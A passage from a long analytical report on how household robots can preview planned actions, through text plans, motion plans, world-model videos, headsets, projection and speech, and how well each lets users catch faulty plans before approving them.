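The catch rate d is s × r, where s is the share of bad plans whose fault is visible in the preview and r is the share of those that the user refuses or corrects. If the fault is visible in a third of the bad plans and the user refuses half of those, d is about 0.17 and the question prevents only €5 of damage. Since r can't exceed 1, d can't exceed s.

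### What each kind of preview can reveal

Suppose the robot plans to pick up the half-full jug, carry it past the laptop and empty it into the sink. This plan could go wrong in at least five ways. The user may want to keep the water. The robot may take the wrong jug if there is a second one on the table. The jug may pass directly over the laptop. A wine glass may be hidden from the camera behind the jug. The jug may slip or spill on the way.

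| Preview | Empties water the user wants | Takes the wrong jug | Passes over the laptop | Hits the hidden glass | Slips or spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | If it mentions emptying | No | No | No | No |
| Task plan | Yes | If it describes the jug | No | No | No |
| Object marked in the image | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Motion plan | No | Yes | Yes | If the robot has mapped the glass | No |
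| Physics simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the model includes the glass | If the values for weight, friction and water are right |
| Generated video | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Unreliably | Unreliably |

The sentence and the task plan, which both come from a language model, are good at revealing misunderstandings. In an example from *RoboThink* (2026), a robot mishears a request for milk and fetches cream cheese. A preview of a few words would expose the mistake. A task plan can reveal more, depending on what it lists. The planner in *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) divides a chore into segments, each with a type (navigation or manipulation), a short description and a test for when it is complete. (VLA stands for vision-language-action model, a learned policy that takes instructions in words.) The completion test is particularly useful to a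 user, because "done when the jug is empty and in the sink" makes it obvious that the robot will pour out the water.

Text short enough to read cannot describe the grip, though. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper handling a cloth, where the contact involves far more detail than a concise description can hold.

To mark the jug in the camera image, the robot needs software that matches the word "jug" to a region of the picture and outlines it. The outline shows which of two jugs the robot will take, if it comes from the same part of the software that selects the target. If a separate recognition program draws the outline, it could mark one jug while the learned policy reaches for the other. The outline can't mark the glass behind the jug, because the camera can't see it.

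A motion plan, which the software computes from a three-dimensional map of the room, is the most exact preview of movement, since the controllers then follow the same path to within a small error. The user can see the jug crossing the laptop and supply the rule about water and electronics that the planner may lack. But the drawing leaves out force. When two fingers squeeze a handle, they hold it if

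2 × μ × F ≥ W

where F is the force from each finger, μ is the friction coefficient and W is the weight. A jug of 1.5 kg weighs about 15 newtons. If μ is 0.5 for a dry handle, each finger has to press with 15 newtons, and if water halves μ, each has to press with 30. A robot that presses with 20 newtons would hold the dry jug and drop the wet one, and the drawn path would look the same in both cases.

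A physics simulation can include those forces. It applies the laws of motion to a digital model of the room and calculates how the jug responds to the hand. However, somebody has to supply the weights and friction values, and nobody has measured how wet the handle is. With μ set at 0.5, the simulated jug would reach the sink, but the real one might not. Mei and colleagues add that physics engines simplify the laws of motion to keep the calculation manageable, and have particular trouble with soft objects. In *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026) write that a policy's results in simulation often correlate poorly with its results in reality because simulated environments miss details such as lighting, reflections, surface textures and the stiffness of the robot's joints.

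A generated video can in principle show all five problems, because it covers the whole scene as well as the robot. It can also show things that won't happen. Mei and colleagues describe videos in which objects appear, vanish or change shape in physically impossible ways. The model has no image of the glass behind the jug, so it has to invent whatever comes into view when the jug moves.

A single picture of the result takes less computation. Poria and colleagues mention a policy called CoT-VLA that generates an image of its goal state before it computes any movement. That image would show where the jug ends up but not how it gets there. Poria and colleagues also point out that most such policies work only from images and words, although handling glass and ceramics calls for a sense of touch. A preview can't include information about grip if the policy has none.

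### Why learned policies are hard to preview

When a robot with a learned policy asks for approval, it has computed only its next short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes chunks as the predominant design because they keep the movement coherent and limit the build-up of errors. If carrying the jug takes ten seconds and each chunk covers one second, the robot has computed only a tenth of the path when it asks for approval.

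The robot could compute all ten chunks in advance from predicted images and play them back once the user approves. The commands would then match the preview, but the robot would not adjust them to new camera images. If the sink tap had swung a few centimetres into the arm's path, the arm would hit it. A policy that keeps using new images can avoid the tap, but only by departing from the path the user approved.

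Hou and colleagues explain that many policies generate movements from random noise, so two runs can differ even if they start from the same image. The robot can make the first chunk of movement match the preview by saving and replaying the exact commands it previewed. It can't do the same for later chunks without giving up its ability to react.

These differences may not affect how often the robot succeeds, so ordinary tests can miss them. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) therefore measures more than success rates on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, two widely used sets of robot tasks. It includes how long successful runs take, how far the arm and gripper travel and how jerkily they move. When the researchers changed the policies' inputs, the successful runs could change substantially even where the success rate held up. A test that only counts jugs in the sink gives the same score to a run that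 passes over the laptop and one that passes beside it.

A robot can avoid part of the problem by using a learned policy only where it needs one. The system in *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* uses a conventional motion planner for navigation and a learned policy for manipulation. A home robot built this way could accurately preview its route from the table to the sink, but not how its hand will move as it lifts the jug. If the laptop is on the same table as the jug, the lift may be the more dangerous part.

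### When the written plan and the movement disagree

Some learned policies write a short text before they move, such as "the jug is on the left; grasp the handle; move to the sink". This text could serve as a ready-made preview, but training doesn't guarantee that it matches the movement, even though the same network produces both. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap" for the mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions. The paper treats this gap as the main bottleneck because the written plan is often correct or easy to correct, but the policy doesn't reliably follow it.

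One way to measure how a policy's reasoning text affects the robot arm's movement is to change the text and observe the arm. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports such an experiment with DeepThinkVLA, a policy whose reasoning is available as plain text. The researchers gave the policy a corrupted instruction, which lowered its success rate on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks in which only the instruction determines the goal. They then replaced its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success while the instruction remained corrupted, which shows that the reasoning text influences the movement.

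*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarizes the same work as finding that the part of the network that produces movements responds to the names of objects, but not to the order of steps or to spatial terms. If this also holds for household robots, "pick up the jug" in a written plan would be fairly good evidence that the robot will go for the jug, but "carry it around the laptop" would be poor evidence of its route. A user who changed "over" to "around" might change the text without changing the route. The plan would also be poor evidence of the order of steps, which matters because emptying the jug before passing the laptop would be safe and emptying it afterwards might not be.

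The 47.8 points show how strongly the text can steer this one policy in simulation. They don't measure how often the robot's movements depart from the text in ordinary use, which would be more useful for judging a preview. A designer would need separate rates for objects, destinations, routes and order, since a text that names the right object 99% of the time could still be wrong about the route half the time.

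*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy reaches its decision. In a human evaluation of a leading model for self-driving cars, better reasoning did not consistently accompany better driving paths. Someone approving an action could rely on unfaithful text if it always predicted the movement, but text with no real connection to the decision may predict it well in familiar situations and fail in unusual ones. Consistent with this, after additional training for faithfulness, the policy responded to rare situations 1.6 times as well as a leading policy. That test used synthetic driving scenes, so it is only indirect evidence about household robots.

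A preview that truthfully describes the plan is no help if the robot can't carry it out. *Mind2Act World* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the controller of a simulated robot. The model completed between 77% and 90% of episodes in three tasks that depended on timing, but none in the five tasks that required continuous contact or a carried load. Four learned policies averaged between 4% and 18% on the precision tasks. A jug of water is a carried load, so the preview "carry the jug to the sink" could accurately describe what the robot attempts even if the robot then drops the jug.

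### How a world model rolls a policy forward

A video preview of a learned policy needs a second network to predict what the robot's camera will see. In symbols:

(ôₜ₊₁, …, ôₜ₊ₕ) = W(oₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

The world model W predicts future images, marked with a hat, from the current images oₜ and the next H movement commands. W is usually somewhat random, so the same commands can give slightly different videos. Hou and colleagues count a realistic video generator as a world model only if the future it predicts changes in the right way when the robot's actions change.

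Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PiL-World*, describe a complete loop between a policy and a world model:

1. The policy receives real camera images and the instruction, and returns a chunk of 50 commands.
2. Software calculates where those commands would put the robot's two grippers and draws the positions as markers on the view from the head camera. The size of each marker shows how far the gripper is open.
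3. The world model combines the markers with the current images and five recent frames. It generates 15 new frames for each camera, one for every third command, so they cover 45 commands.
4. The policy receives the last generated frame as if it were a real image and returns the next 50 commands.

The loop runs for up to five rounds, or 225 commands. Only the first round starts from real images. If the world model draws the jug slightly too far left, the policy reaches too far left in the next round, and the video may then show a successful grasp even though the real jug is somewhere else. If each round had a 90% chance of being accurate, all five would be accurate only 59% of the time.

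The way commands enter the world model strongly affects how well the preview matches the robot's movements. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods by scoring how closely the arm in the video follows its real path. The video model scored 0.158 without any commands and 0.162 when they entered through cross-attention, a common way of feeding text into image generators, so the commands had little effect. The score rose to 0.353 when the commands were given as a picture aligned with the camera image. If the commands don't affect the video, a preview might look convincing, but it would show a generic robot clearing a table and have little connection to what this robot was about to do.

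Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, draw the whole robot in each of its planned positions, leave the rest of the picture grey, and have a video model fill in how the scene responds. They adapted an existing model to do this with only 15 hours of robot data. When they drew the robot more simply, for example as a skeleton, the model handled familiar robots well but sometimes turned an unfamiliar gripper into one from its training videos. A home robot's preview could therefore show a different hand from its own picking up the jug.

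### What the 1X World Model does

The 1X World Model for NEO generates video first and then derives the robot's commands from it, whereas PiL-World starts with commands and predicts the resulting video. As 1X (2026) describes it, the user gives a spoken or written prompt, and a video model uses what the robot sees to generate a video of its future actions. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, then translates the video into movements intended to reproduce it.

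This makes it well suited to showing a user, before NEO moves, which jug the robot will take and where the water will go. The video would be less useful for predicting accidents. A video model prompted with "take the jug to the sink" will probably show the jug arriving there, because that is what the prompt describes. The video also doesn't show how hard the fingers are pressing, so a grip of 20 newtons looks the same as one of 30. The inverse dynamics model may also produce movements that don't quite match the video. And if NEO generates new videos as it works to react to changes, the user will have approved only the first.

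1X says NEO used the system to open a sliding door, iron a shirt and brush a person's hair without earlier examples of those tasks. The announcement doesn't include success rates or any measure of how closely NEO's movements followed the videos.

To predict accidents, a robot could feed the resulting commands into a model that generates video from commands, like PiL-World's, and compare the two videos. The model by Alzayer and colleagues can both predict how a robot's movement will affect objects and generate a robot movement that will move an object as desired. But if one model does both, an error in how it simulates water would probably appear both times, so comparing the results might not reveal it.

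### How closely the videos match real outcomes

Researchers have built most of these world models to test policies without running a real robot thousands of times. In published evaluations, they therefore usually start the real robot and the world model from the same image, run the same policy in both, and compare the success rates.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested an early version of this approach, now known as WorldGym. The model reproduced the movement of robot arms very well but had trouble with realistic interactions between objects. It ranked policies in the right order, but it underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. This would be a problem in a home preview, because the videos would exaggerate success most for the actions least familiar to the robot.

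Ma, Su and colleagues tested PiL-World on three tasks with a real two-armed robot. Three human judges labelled each real run and each video as a success or a failure. They also marked the first obvious hallucination, such as an object that vanished, an arm that jumped, or a block that stayed up without support.

| Task | Success of the real robot | Success in the videos | Average share of the video before the first obvious hallucination |
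|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3% | 68.3% | 83.3% |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 83.9% |
| Stacking blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 43.0% |

The average gap between real and predicted success was 12.0 percentage points, compared with 63.2 for Ctrl-World, an earlier model. The results were worst for block stacking, where small errors in contact grow quickly. In a ten-second video of such a task, the first obvious hallucination would come after 4.3 seconds on average. If carrying a jug were as hard to predict, the video could become unreliable before the jug reached the laptop.

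These tests were also easier than a home would be. The researchers had trained PiL-World on 100 or 200 successful demonstrations of each task, plus some failures, all recorded on the same robot setup they used for the evaluation. A company that sells a robot to thousands of households can't collect that data in every home.

*GigaWorld-1* used far more material. It took 324,000 short video segments from entries by more than 100 teams in a public contest and joined them into complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. In tests of four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket and pouring fries into a box, the contest models used for comparison often predicted more success than the real robot achieved. GigaWorld-1 came closer, but the paper still lists optimism about failures that depend on contact as a problem for future work. A slipping jug is one such failure. The paper includes an encouraging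 example in which GigaWorld-1 correctly predicts a spill, but one example can't show how many spills it would miss.

Quality also fell as the videos went on. In one of the better versions, which had a memory of earlier frames, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images rose from 41 in the first eight seconds of a 40-second video to 122 in the last eight.

PiL-World's predictions were too pessimistic on all three tasks, which would lead users to refuse some good plans. An overly optimistic model does more harm, because it shows the water staying in the jug when the robot would spill it, giving the user a reason to approve.

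### Accurate on average, wrong about this jug

Ma, Su and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between real and predicted success rates. Each data point is the success rate of one saved version of the policy on one task. A high correlation means that when the real robot does better with one combination of version and task than with another, it usually does better in the videos too. This helps an engineer choose between two versions of a policy. But someone approving one trip with a jug needs to know whether that trip will end in a spill, which the correlation does not show.

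A small invented example shows why. Three policies each carry the jug ten times, and before each trip a world model generates a video.

| Policy | Trips with a real spill | Trips with a spill in the video | Real success rate | Predicted success rate | Real spills that the video showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 0 of 1 |
| B | 2, 7 | 5, 10 | 80% | 80% | 0 of 2 |
| C | 1, 3, 6, 8 | 2, 5, 7, 9 | 60% | 60% | 0 of 4 |

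The predicted success rates are exactly right and the correlation is 1, but the videos are wrong about 14 of the 30 trips and show none of the real spills. A user who refused every plan whose video showed a spill would have a catch rate of zero and would refuse 7 of the 23 good plans (30%).

Published average success rates don't show how often a preview matches what the robot then does. In PiL-World's block-stacking test, the real robot succeeded in 50.0% of cases and the videos showed success in 33.3%. With those averages, the videos could have shown the right outcome in as many as 83% of cases, if every predicted success was also a real one, or as few as 17%, if none was.

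When accidents are rare, a world model can be right most of the time and still miss most of them. In the earlier example, the jug had a 3% chance of a bad plan. Suppose every bad plan ends in a spill, and the world model also shows a spill in 3% of its videos, but on trips chosen at random. It would be right about 94% of the time but show only 3% of the real spills. With s at 0.03, even a user who refused every time the video showed a spill would prevent an average of only €0.90 of the €30 expected loss. By the formula, the question would still be worth the €0.08 it costs, but moving the laptop would be worth much more.

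The scoring in GigaWorld-1 comes closer to what an approval step needs, because human judges compared each video with the real outcome of the same episode. They gave 3 for the right outcome in a realistic video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed one, 1 for the wrong outcome in a stable and convincing video, and 0 for the wrong outcome in a video that fell apart. For someone deciding whether to approve an action, a video that scores 1 is worse than one that scores 0, because the person can at least see that something is wrong when a video falls apart. The researchers used these scores mainly to compare world models, and calculated their correlations across contest entries instead of single episodes. They also trained a vision-language model to do the scoring, and it matched the judges' scores on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos, which measures how well software can grade the videos rather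 than how often the videos are right.

To find s for a household robot, a maker would have to save the preview before each trip, let the robot carry the jug somewhere a spill does no harm, and count how many of the real spills the previews had shown. With a spill rate of 3%, a thousand trips would produce about 30 spills. If the previews had shown 15 of them, s would probably lie between about a third and two thirds.

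## Displaying the preview so that people notice a bad plan

A user can miss a fault even when the preview contains it. Suppose the robot draws the jug's path over the laptop as a thin line on a phone. A user who glances at the phone while stirring a sauce may well approve the plan. Such approvals lower r in the formula d = s × r, where r is the share of visible faults that the user refuses or corrects. The display affects r because it determines where the user has to look, how long the picture takes to understand and whether anything covers the fault.

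### What each display needs and what it can show

| Display | What the household needs | Where the user has to be | What it shows well | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or tablet | A phone or tablet | Anywhere with a connection | The wrong jug or the wrong destination | Height and depth |
| Headset with a virtual robot | A headset aligned with the robot's map of the room | Usually in the same room, facing the robot | The arm's path in three dimensions | Anything outside the headset's field of view or behind the drawings |
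| Light projected on the floor or table | A projector on the robot or the ceiling | In the room, with a view of the lit surface | What lies under the path | Height above the surface |
| Speech | A loudspeaker | Within earshot | A misunderstood request | The exact path |
| The robot's own gestures | A head or arm that can point | In the room, watching the robot | The wrong jug | Every later step |

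A phone is the obvious choice because nearly everyone has one and it works from another room. Its main weakness is that the picture is flat. A camera records only directions, so every point on a straight line from the lens lands on the same spot in the image. If the camera is at height H above the table and the jug is at height h and horizontal distance x, the jug appears in front of the piece of table at distance

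D = x × H / (H − h)

Suppose the robot's camera is 75 centimetres above the table top, the laptop is 1.5 metres away, and the robot plans to carry the jug 15 centimetres above the laptop. In the camera's view, the jug seems to be about 1.88 metres away, 38 centimetres behind the laptop, so the dangerous path looks safe. A safe path at the same height, 30 centimetres closer to the camera, appears to run straight across the keyboard. A designer can correct this by adding a view from above or by drawing the jug's shadow on the table, which touches the laptop only if the jug passes over it.

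### Judging an arm's path from a headset

A headset avoids much of this problem because it shows the virtual arm at its true position in the room, with a slightly different image for each eye. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) tested whether this helps people recognise a dangerous movement. They asked 32 participants to judge whether a robot arm's movements would hit blocks on a table, and compared a headset, a flat screen and no visualisation. With the headset, accuracy was 16% higher and the task took 62% less time than with the next best option.

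This is close to what an approval step asks of people. But accuracy combines two kinds of mistake that have very different costs at home. If b is the share of movements that are bad, d the catch rate and f the needless refusal rate, then

accuracy = b × d + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

If half the movements end in a collision, people could reach 85% accuracy by catching 95% of the collisions and rejecting 25% of the safe movements, or by catching only 75% of the collisions and rejecting 5% of the safe movements. When bad plans are rare, people can judge nearly every plan correctly and still catch almost none of the bad ones, just as a world model's videos can fail to show most spills.

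The participants also knew they were looking for collisions with blocks. At the dinner table, the robot could just as well plan to use the wrong jug or discard water the user wanted to keep.

A headset that shortened a 20-second question by 62% would also save only 12 seconds. If fetching the headset and putting it on takes two minutes, that alone costs €0.50 at €15 an hour, more than the €0.40 of damage that a question about the wine glass prevents on average at a catch rate of 0.50. For the jug, the headset could still be worthwhile, because raising the catch rate from 0.50 to 0.58 would prevent another €2.40 of damage on average.

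*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of showing where a mobile robot was about to go, using augmented reality, which draws digital images over the user's view of the real surroundings. According to the summary in *Seeing Thru Walls* (Gu, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021), markers at points along the route worked best, followed by arrows. Both made people more efficient and helped them understand the robot's intentions better. This is a good reason to draw the route and not just the destination, but working efficiently around a robot is different from catching its bad plans.

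### Feeling safe and noticing errors

Later experiments measured trust and comfort more often than whether people noticed errors. Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) measured some of both in *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*. They had 16 people hand an 8-centimetre cube to a robot arm while wearing a HoloLens 2, a see-through Microsoft headset. In half the conditions, the headset drew a wireframe cube at the robot's estimate of the real cube's position, and a transparent gripper where the robot planned to grasp it.

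In half of the conditions, the researchers also gave the robot an artificial error that tilted its estimate of the cube's position and shifted it by about 10 centimetres. Participants had to compensate by moving the cube into the gripper. Each person completed three successful handovers in each of the four conditions.

Without the artificial error, four handovers failed with the drawings and four without them. With the error, ten of 58 handovers failed without the drawings (17%) and four of 52 failed with them (8%). That is encouraging, but a difference of six failures in 110 attempts could easily be chance. People's behaviour gives the result some support. With the drawings, they quickly moved the cube to the right place and held still, whereas without them they kept adjusting as the arm approached.

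The ratings improved more clearly. On a five-point scale, trust rose from 3.06 to 3.94 with the drawings and perceived safety from 3.78 to 4.31. But people felt about equally safe whether the robot had misjudged the cube's position (4.03) or not (4.06). They may have been right, since the arm slowed down for the last 7 centimetres and a soft-fingered gripper reaching for a cube gives people little reason to be afraid. Still, this means people can't rely on how safe they feel to notice such an error.

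The most useful feature of this design for an approval step is that it shows the robot's model of its surroundings as well as its planned actions. If a wireframe jug appears 10 centimetres to the left of the real one, the user can see the mistake without imagining the grasp.

Gu and colleagues used the HoloLens to show people where a robot was behind a wall. Their 18 participants fetched objects from around the corners of a T-junction while a wheeled robot drove out of sight. Headphones played factory noise so that participants couldn't hear the robot coming. Everyone did the task first with nothing displayed, then with a virtual robot at the real robot's position, and finally with an added arrow showing where it was going.

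| | No drawing | Virtual robot | Virtual robot and arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of collision (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Time to fetch an object | 24.6 s | 25.6 s | 25.1 s |
| Time within 50 cm of the robot | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Time within 1 m of the robot | 4.4 s | 5.0 s | 6.0 s |

People felt much safer, were no faster, and on average spent more time close to the robot. Gu and colleagues suggest that knowing the robot's movements makes people more comfortable near it. That is plausible, and standing near a robot can be safe for someone who knows its route. But their objective measures were fetching time and closeness, not collisions or missed hazards. Some of the fall in perceived risk may have come from practice, because everyone saw the three displays in the same order.

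A preview that makes people feel safer without helping them spot faults could make an approval step worse, because someone who feels safe has less reason to look closely. A maker that tests its display only with a trust questionnaire would miss this problem.

The hallway study also shows how inconvenient a headset could be at home. The headset lost track of its position many times, and the participant then had to walk to a marker on the floor, look at it and say "Calibrate". It could draw only within a fairly narrow field of view, so people kept turning their heads to look for the robot.

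### How much to draw

A preview that draws everything the arm will do can hide the problems people need to see. In *ReachVox*, Hauck, Abdlkarim and colleagues (2025) wanted to show people whether a robot arm could reach a row of welding points on a car engine. In a pilot with six people, they tried a preview made of many semi-transparent robots along the planned path. It gave a good impression of how much room the arm would take up, but the overlapping arms cluttered the view and covered important parts of the scene, which made it hard to see where the robot would hit the engine. The researchers left this preview out of their main study. At the dinner table, overlapping transparent arms could hide the laptop in the same way.

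Their alternative surrounds the working area with small coloured spheres instead of drawing the arm's path. The spheres are green where the tip of the arm can reach without a collision and red where the software has found no way to get there. They tested it in virtual reality with 20 people, who rotated, raised and lowered the engine until they believed the robot could reach every point, then pressed an accept button. Participants who were wrong tried again, up to eight times.

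Participants needed 1.48 attempts on average with the spheres and 2.51 without any visual aid, so they wrongly accepted a plan about 0.5 times per task with the spheres and 1.5 times without (slightly more if anyone used up all eight attempts). They also finished in 50 seconds with the spheres, compared with 62 without. They trusted the robot more and made better decisions, though one participant warned that the extra confidence could make people careless.

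This is good evidence that a display can reduce wrong approvals, but the software had already done the hard part by testing 2.6 million arm configurations for each of the engine's 36 possible positions. If a home robot has calculated that its arm will hit the wine glass, it should choose another path instead of colouring the glass red and asking for approval. Such marks would be more useful where the robot lacks information. It could highlight every object the jug will pass over, because its software may not account for water ruining electronics, or shade the space behind the jug that is hidden from its camera.

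Hauck and colleagues also summarise a 2020 study by Gruenefeld and colleagues, in which 18 people had to decide when a robot arm would enter a workspace they shared with it. A headset showed the arm's path as lines, as a virtual arm or as a shaded volume. People felt safest and turned their heads least with the shaded volume. It would suit someone who only needs to keep clear of the robot, but it wouldn't show which jug the robot was going to take.

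The newest experiment also favours drawing less. Tornberg, Torck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, published in September, had ten people control a mobile robot with one arm. The robot had to move a coffee cup and a sandwich between a kitchen table, a living-room table and a bedside table. Participants wore a Meta Quest 3, a consumer headset with cameras that can show the real room, and spent ten minutes with each of four views:

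- Augmented reality: the real room with a few virtual additions, such as a transparent copy of the arm in its intended final position.
- Augmented virtuality: a mostly virtual scene with simple shapes for walls and furniture.
- Virtual reality: only the robot's own data, such as its camera picture and its map of obstacles.
- Adaptive: whichever of these the participant chose, with the option of adding the robot's data to the real room.

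| | Augmented reality | Augmented virtuality | Virtual reality | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 7.7 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 6.9 |
| Objects grasped | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Objects dropped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Collisions | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The differences in mental demand between the two lowest-scoring views and the two highest-scoring ones were statistically significant. The differences in drops and collisions weren't, although a study of ten people could easily miss a real effect. When participants could choose, they spent 83% of the time in plain augmented reality. Some added the robot's map when directing its driving. This suggests that a home preview should start with the real room and the planned movement, and show the rest only on request.

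The participants steered the robot themselves, so nobody had to approve or refuse a plan. A less demanding display may leave people more attention for finding faults, but the experiment didn't test that.

Tornberg and colleagues also report that the headset and the robot sometimes disagreed about where the robot was. They enlarged the furniture in the robot's map by 7 centimetres to allow for alignment errors. If a headset preview is wrong by that much, the user can't tell whether the jug will clear the laptop by 5 centimetres or hit it. The preview could show the margin of error by drawing a thicker path.

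### Light on the table, speech and gestures

Users don't have to wear or hold anything to see a projected preview, and everyone in the room sees the same one. That matters if the person who asked for a clear table doesn't own the laptop on it. In a study by Andersen and colleagues, summarised by Gu and colleagues, people made fewer errors with projected instructions than with a text description or a monitor, and were on average most satisfied with them. Hietanen and colleagues compared a projected work zone with one shown in a HoloLens, and Hauck and colleagues report that the 20 users found the projected version more plausible. This is again the users' opinion, not a measure of whether they notice a bad plan.

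Projection works only on surfaces, so it can't show how high the arm will be. For a jug of water, though, what lies underneath matters most, and a strip of light across the keyboard would show that the jug will pass over it. Light would be much less useful for showing whether the robot's elbow will hit a hanging lamp. Bright sunlight or a glossy table could also make the projection hard to see, and the robot's own arm could cast a shadow over it.

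Speech needs the least equipment and lets users keep their eyes and hands on what they're doing. It works well when one sentence, such as "I'm going to empty the jug", is enough to reveal the fault. It is a poor choice for long plans, because users can't look back at it as they can at a picture, and have to remember the early steps while listening to the later ones.

Before asking for approval, a robot can show which of two jugs it means by turning its head towards it or pointing at it from a safe distance. Newbury and colleagues cite research in which a robot's gaze helped people reach for an object sooner during a handover. But in a study by Fischer and colleagues, which Gu and colleagues mention, people felt more comfortable when an approaching robot kept eye contact than when it looked at its goal. A designer who optimised for comfort would therefore have removed the more informative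 behaviour, looking at the goal.

Familiar gestures can also mislead users. *Explainable Human-Robot Training and Cooperation with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) points out that human-like signals can suggest that a robot perceives and understands as much as a person does. If a robot looks at the jug and then at the laptop, a user may conclude that it has recognised the danger, when its software has only moved the camera.

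### Two systems that show a plan and wait for a yes

In *Vocal Sandbox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2024) built an approval step into a robot arm that takes spoken requests. A language model translates a request into a list of actions the robot knows, such as picking up the candy, moving to the gift bag and letting go. A screen then shows the words the software recognised, the plan, and the object the robot has selected in its camera image. The arm moves once the user confirms.

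Showing the plan next to the image makes it easier to find the source of a mistake. Suppose a user asks the robot to pack the candy and the robot is about to pack a ball. If the plan reads "pack the ball", the language model made the mistake. If the plan reads "pack the candy" but the mark in the image is on the ball, the vision software made it. A user who saw only the words would miss the vision error. The user can correct a vision error by clicking on the right object, and the robot learns from the click.

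Eight people who weren't robotics experts assembled gift bags with the full system and two reduced versions, over 23 hours of robot time in total. With the full system, they spent 22.1% less time supervising and the robot's skills failed 67.1% less often. But the versions differed in what users could teach the robot, so these figures show the value of teaching, not of the preview. The main results cover supervision time, the complexity of the robot's behaviours and failures during execution. They don't include how many bad plans appeared on the screen or how many of these plans users rejected, so the share of bad plans that users caught can't be calculated from them.

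Teaching also changes what the user has to check. Once someone has taught the robot what "pack" means, a plan can consist of a single line that stands for several movements, which is quicker to read but hides the individual steps. If a home robot had learned "clear the table" this way, it would need to show the individual steps at least for the jug.

*Vocal Sandbox* also includes a preview with a drawn path, but the gift-bag participants didn't use it. One of the researchers used it in a separate two-hour session to make a 52-second LEGO film with the robot as camera operator. The researcher taught the robot each camera movement by guiding its arm once, and the software then calculated complete paths for new shots. Most learned policies don't compute a whole path in advance, but this method does, so the software could draw it. An expert who has just taught a movement is also unusually likely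 to notice when its path looks wrong.

The system by Wang and colleagues, of the Honda Research Institute in Germany, acts the plan out. For example, a user wearing a HoloLens might ask for an iced tea. The planner can heat the water in the kettle or the microwave, and cool the tea in the fridge or with ice cubes. Before the real robot does anything, a virtual copy appears over its body, along with virtual copies of the objects around it. The virtual robot then performs the plan with the virtual objects, and the user approves or corrects the plan.

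A rehearsal of this kind can reveal a wrong cup, an unwanted appliance or steps in the wrong order, without requiring the user to read a list. It could also show the jug passing over the laptop, if the virtual arm follows the path the real arm will take. However, it won't show water spilling from the jug unless somebody has programmed it to.

Rehearsal also takes time. If the virtual robot acted out a ten-minute chore at normal speed, watching it would cost €2.50, and the user might as well do the chore themselves instead. Watching the ten seconds with the jug would cost about €0.04. It would therefore make sense to rehearse only the risky movements and summarise the others in words. Playing the whole chore at four times the speed would still cost over €0.60 and could make a brief fault easier to miss.

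Wang and colleagues demonstrate their system without a user study. Like *Vocal Sandbox*, their demonstration shows that a robot can present a plan and wait for an answer, but it doesn't measure how often people refuse a bad one.

### When the user is in another room

Most of these displays assume that the user can see the robot. Someone who has sent it to the kitchen while working upstairs can't see a line projected on the table or a gesture towards the jug. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (March 2026), Zhao, Duggi and Yuan studied this situation with 30 participants. Each asked for water, a snack or fruit, and a mobile robot with an arm went to another room to fetch it.

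In one condition, the participant heard nothing about the fetching robot's progress unless the task finally failed. In the other, a humanoid robot called Pepper stayed with the participant and reported on the work aloud and on its tablet, using simple states such as navigating, searching, grasping and delivering. If the fetching robot failed, Pepper explained the problem and asked whether to try again.

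| | No reports | Reports from Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent attending to the task | 15.8% | 84.6% |
| Time before the robot started | 33.5 s | 49.9 s |
| Time to carry out the task | 162.6 s | 137.3 s |
| Total time | 196.1 s | 187.3 s |
| Successful tasks | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The researchers used video to measure attention as the share of working time that people spent facing something relevant to the task. The reports raised that share more than fivefold, and 83% of participants preferred to have them. Total times didn't differ significantly. The robot worked faster with reports, but the researchers think this may be because it happened to have fewer grasping problems.

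The study concerns status reports, not the approval of plans. Users confirmed their request at the start and agreed to new attempts after a failure, but they never saw a faulty plan that they could refuse. The reports wouldn't have helped them much to notice a fault, because "grasping" could describe picking up the right jug or the wrong one, and users can't tell from "delivering" that the jug is about to pass over a laptop.

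More attention is not always an advantage, either. Based on the averages in the table, people attended to the task for roughly 116 seconds per errand with the reports and 26 seconds without them. The extra 90 seconds cost about €0.38, nearly five times as much as a 20-second question. People who send a robot to fetch a drink usually want to do something else in the meantime. An approval step needs their attention only briefly, before the risky movement.

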